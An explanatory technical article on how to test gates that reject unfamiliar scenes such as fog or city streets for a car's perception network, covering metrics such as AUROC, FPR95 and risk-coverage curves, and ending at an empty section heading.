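# Testing whether a car's perception system safely rejects unfamiliar scenes such as fog, tunnels and city streets

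## What a rejection gate does and what a test of it compares

A rejection gate determines whether a car should act on the output of its perception network, the neural network that labels parts of a camera image as, for example, a lorry or a lane marking. Engineers train this network on a large set of labelled images that covers only certain places, weather and light. If the training images all show sunny highways, the network will still produce labels when the car drives into fog, a tunnel or a city street, and some of those labels may be wrong even though the network gives them high confidence. The gate scores each input for unfamiliarity. When the score is too high, the gate withholds the network's output and the car uses a fallback instead.

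A network's training domain is the range of places, weather and light in its training data. Scenes inside that domain are called familiar scenes, and those outside it are called outlier scenes. Researchers also call the gate a supervisor, safety cage, safety monitor or out-of-distribution detector. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) complained that developers mostly tested each gate on a selected scenario with a selected metric. They proposed a common set of tests, one of which compared simulated sunny highways with fog and city streets.

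### One frame, from camera to fallback

A network might classify the object ahead as a lorry, car or pedestrian. Its layers turn each camera frame into three raw scores, say 4 for lorry, 1 for car and 0 for pedestrian. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the network's confidence.

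The gate uses a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher the less familiar the input. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, calculate it by subtracting the largest softmax value from 1, and accept the frame if the result is below a threshold. The lorry frame has an anomaly score of 0.064, so with a threshold of 0.3 the gate accepts it and passes the label "lorry" to the software that plans the car's path. Had the raw scores been 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, the largest softmax value would have been 0.43 and the anomaly score 0.57, and the gate would have rejected the frame. Lowering the threshold makes the gate reject more familiar scenes as well as more outlier scenes.

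Other gates ignore the network's confidence. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts gates partly by the data they use. Some examine the raw image, for instance by having a second network compress and rebuild it. A network trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. Others compare activity in the network's inner layers with patterns recorded during training. This activity is very informative, but nobody has settled which layer to use. Gates that use the final output are the easiest to build, but they seem to perform worse when the task is to catch the network's actual errors.

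After a rejection, the car needs something safe to do. Henriksson and colleagues imagined a "safe-track", a separate software path without machine learning, which engineers could certify by conventional methods. Such a path is hard to provide because a car that depends on cameras often has no simple controller that can manage without the network. Ferreira and colleagues found that the default in practice is to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing over control is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and braking hard may be unsafe on a highway. Milder remedies sometimes exist, such as a backup sensor or an image filter that removes haze.

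### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar scene

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a very common family, confidence does not automatically fall as scenes become stranger. These networks consist of units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

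Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From then on, each class score changes at its own constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the top class and the runner-up keeps widening. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in the top class approaches 100% for almost any starting image, provided no two classes share the same linear part. For example, if two classes have scores of 3α and 2α, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and above 99.99% at α = 10.

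Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledged. Their measurements give some evidence that networks are also overconfident on unfamiliar images within the valid pixel range. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. On real photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the network's average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. A foggy highway differs less from the training data than either of these, so the results explain how the fault can arise but do not establish how large it is on a road.

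Training can reduce this overconfidence. When the same researchers also trained the network to give even confidence across classes on noise images, including the worst cases near each one, average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. It stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs that look similar to the training images but show other things. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score provably dominates far from the training data. That guarantee also concerns distant inputs, and outliers close to the training data may be harder to reject.

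A gate that relies on a network's confidence can wrongly accept an unfamiliar image when the network is confident about it. In one of the 2022 tests by Henriksson and colleagues, a network called VGG16 reacted so strongly to random noise that a noise image got a higher anomaly score than a familiar photograph only about a third of the time.

### Unfamiliar, out of bounds, or wrong

People often confuse three questions about a frame. Is the scene unlike the training data? Is it outside the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the driving function was designed to work? Is the network's output wrong? Engineers can answer the first, as far as possible, from the training data, and the second from a design document. The third depends on both what is actually in the scene and the network, so replacing the network can change the answer even if the scene stays the same.

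Imagine a function whose designers trained it on sunny highways, including some roadworks, and approved it for highways in sunshine or light fog, but not for roadworks. The answers then come apart:

| Frame | Unlike the training data? | Outside the design domain? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway in light fog, lorry labelled as a lorry | Yes | No | No |
| Clear, sunny highway, grey van labelled as road surface | No | No | Yes |
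| Sunny highway with roadworks, all labels correct | No | Yes | No |
| City street, cyclist labelled as a road sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed on CIFAR-10 that the first question and the third can have different answers. As they brightened the test photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Yet it labelled one cat correctly even at the strongest setting, and it labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. They also found no principled way to decide at which step a photograph becomes an outlier. Fog poses the same problem because it thickens gradually.

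They then simulated a perfect outlier detector, which rejects every outlier and accepts every familiar image, across 54 combinations of data set and network. When the outliers were new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. When the outliers were brightened, blurred or coarsened versions of familiar photographs, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs. These percentages depend on the proportion of outliers in the test. With fewer outliers, a larger share of the errors falls on familiar images, and outliers are presumably rarer on most drives than in these test sets.

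Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a gate by the errors it catches, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts that rule. The rule is better for a safety claim, but the first question is still useful because testers can label a frame as foggy without knowing every object in it, and the label remains valid when the network changes. The network may also produce a correct output in thick fog by luck. Ferreira and colleagues sensibly say that gates that read only the raw image are effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it.

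### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Fog, darkness and water drops on a lens change how a scene looks but not what is in it. Researchers call this covariate shift. The content of a scene can also change, to varying degrees. An overturned lorry belongs to a known class, but the training images may never have included one in that position. Winter coats are similarly unfamiliar to a pedestrian detector trained in summer. The extreme case is an object from a class the network lacks, such as a dog crossing the road, because no correct label is available. For a highway-trained network, a city street usually combines several of these changes, with known classes in new arrangements, new kinds of road and perhaps some entirely new objects.

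The distinction affects how useful a rejection is. Rejecting an output always removes an error when the classifier has no right answer to give, but rejecting a foggy frame may remove a good output. Henriksson and colleagues' 2019 framework treats every output on an outlier scene as wrong, which is true by definition for new classes but too harsh for light fog. A haze filter or a backup sensor may also help with the foggy frame, but neither will help with the overturned lorry.

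### The four outcomes of a test

Testing a gate requires a set of familiar frames, a set of outlier frames, and a record of whether the gate accepted or rejected each one. From here on, outliers count as positives.

| | Gate rejects | Gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier scene | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Familiar scene | False positive | True negative |

Suppose a test has 200 outlier frames and 800 familiar ones, and the gate rejects 180 of the outlier frames and 40 of the familiar ones. The true positive rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 40/800, or 5%. Researchers who judge a gate by the network's errors use the same four terms but define a positive as a frame with a wrong output. If the network had labelled 50 of the 180 rejected outlier frames correctly, these researchers would count those 50 as false positives instead of true positives, even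 though the gate's decisions were the same.

Both kinds of mistake can injure people. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports workshops where practitioners from the Swedish car industry discussed a camera system that detects animals. If such a system misses an animal, the car could hit it, and a false alarm could make the car brake suddenly and be hit from behind. A rejection gate that uses braking as its fallback has the same trade-off.

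### The safety cage and ISO 21448

The idea of putting a guard around a complicated function predates rejection gates. Borg and colleagues trace the car industry's version to Heckemann and colleagues, who proposed a safety cage, an independent mechanism that monitors the sensor input and separates a valid area of operation from an invalid one that can lead to hazards. When the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action such as an emergency stop. Part of the appeal is easier certification. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades safety-critical functions from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development practices. Heckemann and colleagues argued that a comparatively simple cage could meet a high grade while the complex function inside it followed ordinary quality management.

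In the Swedish workshops, the function inside the cage became a neural network, and the invalid area became input unlike the network's training data. Checking for low confidence is not enough to draw that boundary. Kush Varshney and colleagues, whose work Borg's group reviewed, had argued that a safe reject option must trigger both near the border between classes and wherever there are too few training examples. Low confidence is a fair sign of the first case, but the results of Hein and colleagues show why it can miss the second.

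ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A network that mislabels a lorry in fog has not malfunctioned in that sense, because every component works as built. ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. It first appeared in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a forerunner of a full standard. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the specification divides all possible events into four areas: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Developers try to shrink the two unsafe areas. Identifying a hazard moves it from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and mitigating it moves it to known safe.

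Henriksson's group count driving in environments too different from the training data as a major hazard, and argue that the process should end in a formal requirement for a gate. Such a gate is difficult to test because it is most valuable against unknown unsafe scenes, and a test set contains only scenes that someone thought of. Good results on fog are evidence that the gate handles fog, but extending that conclusion to scenes nobody listed requires a further argument.

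### Can one neural network guard another?

Many gates are themselves neural networks, which Henriksson and colleagues described in 2019 as a "catch-22". If engineers cannot verify the first network, adding a second that they cannot verify either may not make the system safer. They answered that safety engineers routinely rely on redundancy, using two independently implemented components for similar functions so that one can compensate if the other fails. They did not settle the question and recommended exploring all the options.

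The reply depends on the network and the gate failing independently. Suppose the network errs on one outlier frame in ten and the gate accepts one in ten. If the two failures are independent, a wrong output gets through on one outlier frame in a hundred. If they always occur on the same frames, it gets through on one in ten, the same rate as with no gate. A gate that reads the network's own confidence is clearly not independent of it. One that examines the raw image is more likely to be, although it usually learns from the same training images and may be affected by the same gaps in them.

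So a neural gate can add safety, and testers have to measure how much it adds on the frames where the perception network fails. But using a neural gate weakens the certification argument for the safety cage, because that argument depends on the guard being much simpler than the system it protects.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs such as Hein's show that a failure is possible and under what conditions, but not how often it happens on roads. Experiments on small photographs are easy to repeat with many networks and gates, but photographs of subjects such as frogs are poor substitutes for road scenes. Recorded road images include real weather and streets, but the car in a recording cannot respond to the gate. The recordings therefore show which frames the gate would have rejected, not what would have happened next.

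In a driving simulation, the gate's decisions affect how the car drives, so testers can run the same scenario with and without the gate and compare the crashes. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on fixed images had missed, which is a reason to be cautious about good results on still frames. However, simulated fog is only as realistic as the software that produces it. Investigations of cars on public roads, such as those into how Tesla's software detects a degraded camera view, involve real consequences, but they start from crashes and complaints and seldom include a count of the times the system worked.

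## Measuring how well the gate tells outlier scenes from familiar ones

Suppose a test has 1,000 sunny highway frames and 100 fog frames. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate rejects 50 of the highway frames and 95 of the fog frames, so its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of rejected frames that are outliers, here 95 of 145, or 65.5%. Coverage is the share of all frames that the gate accepts.

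All of these figures change with the threshold. In this invented test, five thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Highway frames rejected (of 1,000) | Fog frames rejected (of 100) | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 70 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 95 | 65.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 99 | 33.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 100 | 25.0% | 63.6% |
| 0.05 | 950 | 100 | 9.5% | 4.5% |

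Each separation metric is either a summary of such a table across all thresholds or a reading from one row.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. For the fog test, the true positive rate is 70% at a false positive rate of 1%, 95% at 5%, and 100% at 30%. A gate that scores frames at random follows the diagonal. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and for the fog test it is 0.98 when the points in the table are joined with straight lines.

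The AUROC equals the probability that a random fog frame gets a higher anomaly score than a random highway frame, with ties counting half. In this test, the fog frame has the higher score in about 98,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that familiar frames tend to score higher than outliers. This happened in the 2022 tests by Henriksson and colleagues, with the same random noise that misled the softmax gate on VGG16. A gate built on ODIN, a method that slightly alters each image before reading the softmax output, had an AUROC of only 5.5% on that noise. Reversing the scores would have corrected this result but spoiled the one for photographs, where the same combination of ODIN and VGG16 had an AUROC of 86% to 88%.

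Engineers cannot use AUROC alone to choose a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. If they halved every score in the fog test, AUROC would still be 0.98, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would reject nothing. Performance at one threshold does not determine AUROC either. At 0.5, the 95 rejected fog frames all score higher than the 950 accepted highway frames, so 90,250 pairs are ordered correctly. The 5 missed fog frames all score lower than the 50 rejected highway frames, so 250 pairs are ordered incorrectly. The row for 0.5 does not show how the other 9,500 pairs are ordered, so AUROC could be anywhere from 0.90 to just under 1.

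Much of the area under the ROC curve also comes from thresholds that no car would use. In the fog test, more than 70% of the area lies at false positive rates above 30%. A gate can therefore have a higher AUROC than another and still perform worse at the thresholds a car would use. Henriksson and colleagues compared ODIN with the plain softmax gate on four networks, using Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, as the outliers. ODIN had the higher AUROC on all four, but on three of them it rejected more familiar images when both gates were set to catch 95% of the outliers. In the largest difference, ODIN rejected 62.9% of familiar images and the softmax gate rejected 58.1%.

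Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score for telling outliers from familiar inputs is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an input is among the outliers divided by how probable it is among the familiar inputs. No other score catches more outliers at the same false positive rate. The ratio depends on the outliers, so the best score for fog is generally not the best one for city streets.

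### Precision when outliers are rare

The fog test has one outlier for every ten familiar frames. Suppose that in service only 1 frame in 1,000 is an outlier, and the gate keeps its 95% true positive rate and 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are outliers and the gate rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 familiar frames, which is 4,995. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 5,090, or about 1.9%.

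The gate is no worse than before. Familiar frames now outnumber outliers by 999 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, so the same 5% produces about a hundred times as many false rejections for each true one. If π is the share of outliers, the general formula is:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how wrong an estimate of precision can be without the formula. A detector unrelated to driving had a precision of 100% on a pool of data where every case was positive, and 91% on a pool where 82% were. On a third pool, where 10.5% of cases were positive, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. Averaging the precision from the first two pools would have given an estimate of 95.5%.

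The gate in the fog test would need a false positive rate of about 0.095% to reach even 50% precision when 1 frame in 1,000 is an outlier. That is less than one false rejection per 1,000 highway frames, which a test with only 1,000 such frames can barely measure. This field customarily uses a false positive rate of 5% as its reference point, which is far too high for a gate that runs continuously. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on detectors of unsafe and invented text, notes that privacy researchers use a stricter standard and report the true positive rate at false positive rates below 0.1%. Whether a gate with low precision is still useful depends on how harmful a false rejection is compared with a miss.

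The precision-recall curve shows the problem by plotting precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate. One common way to calculate the area under the curve, called AUPRC or AUPR, is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and add the results. For the fog test, this gives 0.70 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.655 + 0.04 × 0.331 + 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.79. With 1 outlier in 1,000, AUPRC falls to 0.05, while AUROC remains 0.98. A random gate would get about 0.09 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, because its precision equals the share of outliers.

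Henriksson and colleagues recommended the precision-recall curve in 2019 for this kind of imbalance. But the curve depends on the share of outliers in the test set, which can differ from the share on the road. Their fog test had 787 fog images and 788 highway images. An AUPRC from such an evenly split test looks better than it would on the road, so testers should recalculate it for the share of outliers they expect in service.

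### Readings at a single threshold

The 2019 framework adds several metrics that each describe one point on a curve. One is the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate (TPR05), which is 95% in the fog test. It suits engineers who have a fixed limit on false rejections, if that limit is near 5%. It can also reveal poor performance when the AUROC looks respectable. Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax gate with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, and measured an AUROC of 0.857 but a TPR05 of only 28.4%.

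Precision at 95% recall, P95, is 65.5% in the fog test. Precision depends on the proportion of outlier images in the test. With equal numbers of familiar and outlier images, the softmax gate had a P95 of 62.3%, which implies a false positive rate of about 57%. The gate therefore rejected more than half of the familiar images, even though most of its rejections were correct.

With equal numbers of outlier and familiar images, P95 cannot fall below 0.95/1.95, or 48.7%, even if the gate rejects every familiar image. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, the follow-up study by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), lists P95 values of about 1% or less in its results table, which are impossible for sets of equal size. The neighbouring column has values of 55% to 80%, so the two columns have probably been swapped.

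The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, FPR95, is the share of familiar frames that the gate rejects when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the outliers. It is 5% in the fog test and would be about 95% for a random gate. Unlike P95, it does not depend on the mix of familiar and outlier frames, but testers need the outliers' scores to find the threshold.

FNR95 is the false negative rate at a 95% false positive rate. To measure it, testers lower the threshold until the gate rejects 95% of the familiar scenes, then calculate the share of outliers it still accepts. In the fog test it accepts none. Any outlier it did accept would score as more familiar than almost all real highway frames, and Henriksson and colleagues rightly call such overconfidence dangerous. In 2021 they suggested that a low FNR95 would probably matter more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical application,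 which seems too strong because no car could operate while rejecting 19 out of 20 familiar frames. FNR95 is more useful for finding the worst misses than for predicting performance in service. The softmax gate from 2019, for example, had an excellent FNR95 of 0.22% but missed 71.6% of the outliers at a false positive rate of 5%.

Coverage at full anomaly detection (CBFAD) is the share of all inputs that the gate still accepts once the threshold is low enough to reject every outlier. In the fog test, that threshold is 0.2, where the gate accepts 700 of the 1,100 frames, or 63.6%. A perfect gate would reach 90.9%, because 1,000 of the 1,100 frames are familiar. This maximum depends on the share of outliers, so comparing values between tests can mislead. In the 2019 driving images, one gate separated outliers from familiar scenes perfectly in both the fog and city tests, but its CBFAD was 0.5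 on fog and 0.62 on city streets. The city value was higher only because that test contained fewer outliers, 488 instead of 787.

A single frame can also determine the result. If someone mislabelled one clear highway frame as fog, the threshold might have to fall until the gate rejected nearly everything. The softmax gate scored zero on this metric for photographs. Henriksson and colleagues dropped the metric in 2021 because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet overlap, so no gate could be expected to separate them fully.

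### Similar abbreviations, different quantities

The meaning of "FPR95" depends on whether researchers count outliers or familiar inputs as positives. In the 2022 work by Henriksson and colleagues, it is the share of familiar images rejected when the gate rejects 95% of the outliers. In the paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), it is the share of outliers accepted when the gate accepts 95% of the familiar images. This second version equals 100% minus TPR05 when TPR05 is calculated with outliers as positives. Both versions are 5% in the fog test, but for the 2019 softmax gate the first is about 57% and the second about 72%.

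The confusion persists in recent work. *GOLD* (2025), on outliers in graph data, describes FPR95 both ways in one paragraph. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, counts outliers as positives but measures the false positive rate when 95% of the familiar data is classified correctly. Read literally, this definition would always give 5%, so the reported number is presumably the share of outliers accepted.

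Other terms can be confusing too. AUPR-In is the area under the precision-recall curve when familiar inputs are the positives, and AUPR-Out is the area when outliers are the positives. The ODIN paper defines "detection error" as the average of the two error rates when the gate accepts 95% of the familiar images, but *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as the lowest average at any threshold. A test report should spell out which frames each metric counts and which rate is fixed at 95%.

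### Setting the threshold without the test outliers

A car on the road uses one threshold for every scene, but benchmarks often set a new threshold for each set of outliers. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) measured how much this matters by applying ODIN to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and testing it on three outlier sets: Tiny ImageNet, LSUN's scene photographs, and house numbers.

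| How the threshold was set | Familiar images rejected | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar images only | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| From a separate outlier set, CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| Afresh for each test set, so that both error rates match | 4.7%, 4.4% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 18.5% |

The last row looks best overall, but it requires three different thresholds, and engineers could choose them only if they knew the outliers in advance. With one threshold set from familiar images, the gate missed half of the house numbers, even though AUROC for that set was 89.9%.

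The simplest sound way to set a highway gate's threshold is to take a separate set of highway frames, used neither for training nor for the final test, and choose the score that 5% of them exceed, or a smaller percentage if fewer false rejections are acceptable. This controls the false rejection rate as long as the road resembles those frames, but it doesn't limit how many outliers the gate misses. Engineers who want to use outliers to set the threshold can follow *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), which learns the rejection rule with one outlier set and evaluates it on another. For instance, they could tune the gate on rain and test it on fog. If they tuned and tested it on the same fog, they would probably overestimate how well it detects other kinds of outliers.

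### Why a perfect AUROC still needs a plot

An AUROC of 1 means only that every outlier scores higher than every familiar scene, whether the gap is wide or tiny. If familiar highway frames score between 0.1 and 0.3, fog frames between 0.8 and 0.9, and city frames between 0.31 and 0.5, AUROC is 1 for both fog and city. A threshold of 0.4 would catch all the fog frames but miss many of the city frames, and a slight rise in the highway scores, for example from a dirty lens, would make them overlap with the city scores.

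In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues tested their gate on simulated fog and simulated city streets. It had perfect scores on both for every separation metric they reported, including an AUROC and an AUPRC of 1, except for the coverage figure, which differed only because of the mix of familiar and outlier images. But histograms of the anomaly scores showed that the city images were much closer to the highway images than the fog images were.

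Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric called AUTC to measure the gap between the scores of outlier and familiar scenes. They plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. AUTC is 0 for a perfect gate with complete separation and 0.5 for a random one. It penalises narrow gaps, but it requires scores between 0 and 1 and changes if engineers rescale them, even if they rescale the threshold to match and every decision stays the same. The plots are more useful because they show how far the threshold can move before errors appear.

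### Consecutive frames, repeated alarms and time to warning

All these metrics ignore the order of frames in a drive. Suppose the 100 fog frames were recorded at 10 frames a second as a car drove into a fog bank. The true positive rate is 95% wherever the 5 missed frames fall. If they are scattered, the gate may warn on the first frame and then miss some later ones. If they are the first 5, the warning comes half a second late, and at 110 km/h the car has travelled another 15 metres.

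The false positive rate also doesn't show how false rejections are spread over time. At 10 frames a second, a rate of 5% amounts to 1,800 rejected highway frames an hour. These could be 1,800 separate flickers or 18 false alarms of ten seconds each, and a fallback that brakes the car would respond very differently to each. Requiring three rejections in a row would remove the isolated flickers, but it would delay every true warning by at least two frames and would not remove the long false alarms.

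*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers a more suitable framework, developed for monitoring predictions of how other road users will move. It treats the entry into an outlier scene as a change at an unknown moment and measures two quantities. The first is the average delay from entry to alarm, in the worst case over the moment of entry and the data before it. The second is the mean time to a false alarm during familiar driving. A stricter limit on false alarms usually means a longer delay.

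A gate can also use earlier frames as input. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that finds objects in laser scans. The positives are frames in which the network missed an object. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false positive rate from 81.8% to 75.9% at a true positive rate of 95%. The improvement is small, and the monitor would still reject about three-quarters of the frames in which the network missed no objects.

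Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, scored whole events instead of frames. Their monitor predicts collisions rather than detecting unfamiliar scenes, but the scoring method would also suit a rejection gate. They merged consecutive alarms into one event and called it false if no dangerous situation occurred during it or in the next three seconds. They counted a dangerous situation as detected if an alarm came during it or in the three seconds before it.

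On recorded drives, Xiong and colleagues' better monitor had an AUROC of about 90% with each of four planning systems. But when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, it detected only 34% to 54% of the dangerous situations, depending on the planner, and detecting 71% to 84% required a false alarm every 30 seconds. These figures don't show how much time the car had to react, because an alarm in the middle of a dangerous situation counts as much as one three seconds before it. A tolerable rate for a real car might be one false alarm an hour, but they could not measure detection at that rate because their test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving.

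## Measuring whether rejecting is safer than accepting

A gate can separate fog from sunshine well and still not make a car safer. If the network labels most foggy frames correctly, many rejections discard correct outputs, and after every rejection the car depends on a fallback that has its own risks. Testers therefore have to weigh the errors a gate removes against the rejections it makes.

### Chow's rule

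C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition from the 1950s, gave the basic rule for this trade. Suppose that acting on a wrong output costs E, rejecting a frame costs R whatever the output would have been, and acting on a correct output costs nothing. If the output is wrong with probability p, accepting the frame has an expected cost of p × E. Rejecting it costs R. Rejection is cheaper when p × E is greater than R, so the rule is:

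reject when p > R / E

If an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the gate should reject every frame with an error probability above 5%. If an error is only three times as bad, the limit rises to 33%. If a rejection is as bad as an error, the gate should never reject anything.

The softmax gate fits this rule because its anomaly score, 1 minus the confidence, is an estimate of p. Setting the threshold at 0.3 amounts to assuming that an error is 3.3 times as bad as a rejection. However, the results of Hein and colleagues show that this estimate can be very poor on unfamiliar scenes.

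Calibrating a network adjusts its confidence so that, for example, outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This doesn't necessarily improve how well a gate ranks frames. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) compared calibration and ranking on the same medical predictions and found that one improved as the other worsened. Applying Chow's rule directly requires accurate probabilities, but good ranking is enough if the gate's threshold is set from measured error rates.

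### Errors removed in the fog test

Suppose that in the invented test with 1,000 highway frames and 100 fog frames, the network errs on 2% of the highway frames and 30% of the fog frames, and that within each group its errors are independent of the gate's decisions. Without a gate, the network produces 20 + 30 = 50 wrong outputs, a risk of 4.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate rejects 50 highway frames and 95 fog frames. Among the 955 frames it accepts, 19 + 1.5 = 20.5 outputs are wrong on average, so the risk falls to 2.1% at a coverage of 86.8%.

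The gate made 145 rejections and removed 29.5 errors, or 4.9 rejections per error removed. It is worth using only if an error is more than about 4.9 times as harmful as a rejection. Almost all of the benefit comes from the fog, where it takes 3.3 rejections to remove an error, compared with 50 on the highway.

The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors left | Risk | Rejections per error removed | Extra rejections per extra error removed |
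|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 50 | 4.55% | – | – |
| 0.8 | 92.7% | 28.8 | 2.82% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 20.5 | 2.15% | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 72.8% | 16.3 | 2.03% | 8.9 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 63.6% | 14 | 2.00% | 11.1 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 1 | 2.00% | 21.4 | 50 |

Engineers should choose the threshold using the last column, which compares each row with the one above it. If an error is as bad as six rejections, a threshold of 0.5 is better than no gate, but 0.8 is better still. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 makes sense only if an error is worse than 7.8 rejections.

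The break-even point also depends on how common fog is. If only 1 frame in 1,000 is foggy, the gate with a threshold of 0.5 makes 5,090 rejections in 100,000 frames and removes about 128 errors. With the same gate and network, that is 40 rejections per error removed instead of 4.9.

A real gate may do better or worse than the independence assumption implies. In the best case, the 50 rejected highway frames include all 20 errors and the network labels the 5 missed fog frames correctly, so no errors remain. In the worst case, the gate rejects only correctly labeled highway frames and misses 5 fog frames that the network gets wrong, which leaves a risk of 2.6%. Testers need to know which outputs were wrong to judge whether a gate makes the car safer, because separation metrics are the same in both cases, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%.

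### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots the share of wrong outputs among accepted frames (risk) against the share of frames accepted (coverage) as the threshold changes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the curve's theory and Geifman and El-Yaniv with applying it to deep networks. Some researchers plot accuracy against coverage instead. On street images such as those in Cityscapes, testers can count pixels rather than frames.

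In the fog test, the curve drops from 4.5% at full coverage to 2% once the gate has rejected all the fog. It then stays flat because the anomaly score is unrelated to whether the network gets a highway frame wrong. If the score were also higher for highway frames that confuse the network, such as those with glare, the curve would keep dropping.

Engineers can take two useful readings from the curve. The first is the coverage at which the system recovers its original accuracy, called CBPL in the 2019 framework by Henriksson and colleagues. They mix outliers into the test, which raises the risk, and then lower the threshold until the risk returns to its level on familiar scenes alone. Some gates never reach that level. In the fog test, the original risk was 2%, and the gate returns to it at 63.6% coverage, after rejecting every fog frame and 300 highway frames.

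The other reading is coverage at a fixed error rate, which is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a limit the engineers choose. Among the thresholds in the table, the gate reaches 92.7% coverage at a risk limit of 3% and 72.8% at a limit of 2.1%. No threshold meets a limit of 1%. *SIEVES* (2026) reports this metric at limits from 1% to 30% for systems that answer questions about unfamiliar images. *COVER* (2026), on classifying sleep stages, trains the score to maximise coverage at one chosen limit. This approach suits a car, which has to meet a single safety target.

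A measured risk is only an estimate. If the gate accepts 955 frames and the network errs on 20 of them, the measured risk is 2.1%, but we can say with 95% confidence only that the true risk is below about 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this kind of binomial bound in an algorithm that chooses the threshold so that the risk stays below a limit with high probability. The guarantee covers frames drawn from the same source as the sample used to set the threshold, and does not extend to a kind of fog that was absent from that sample.

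### Counting every outlier as an error

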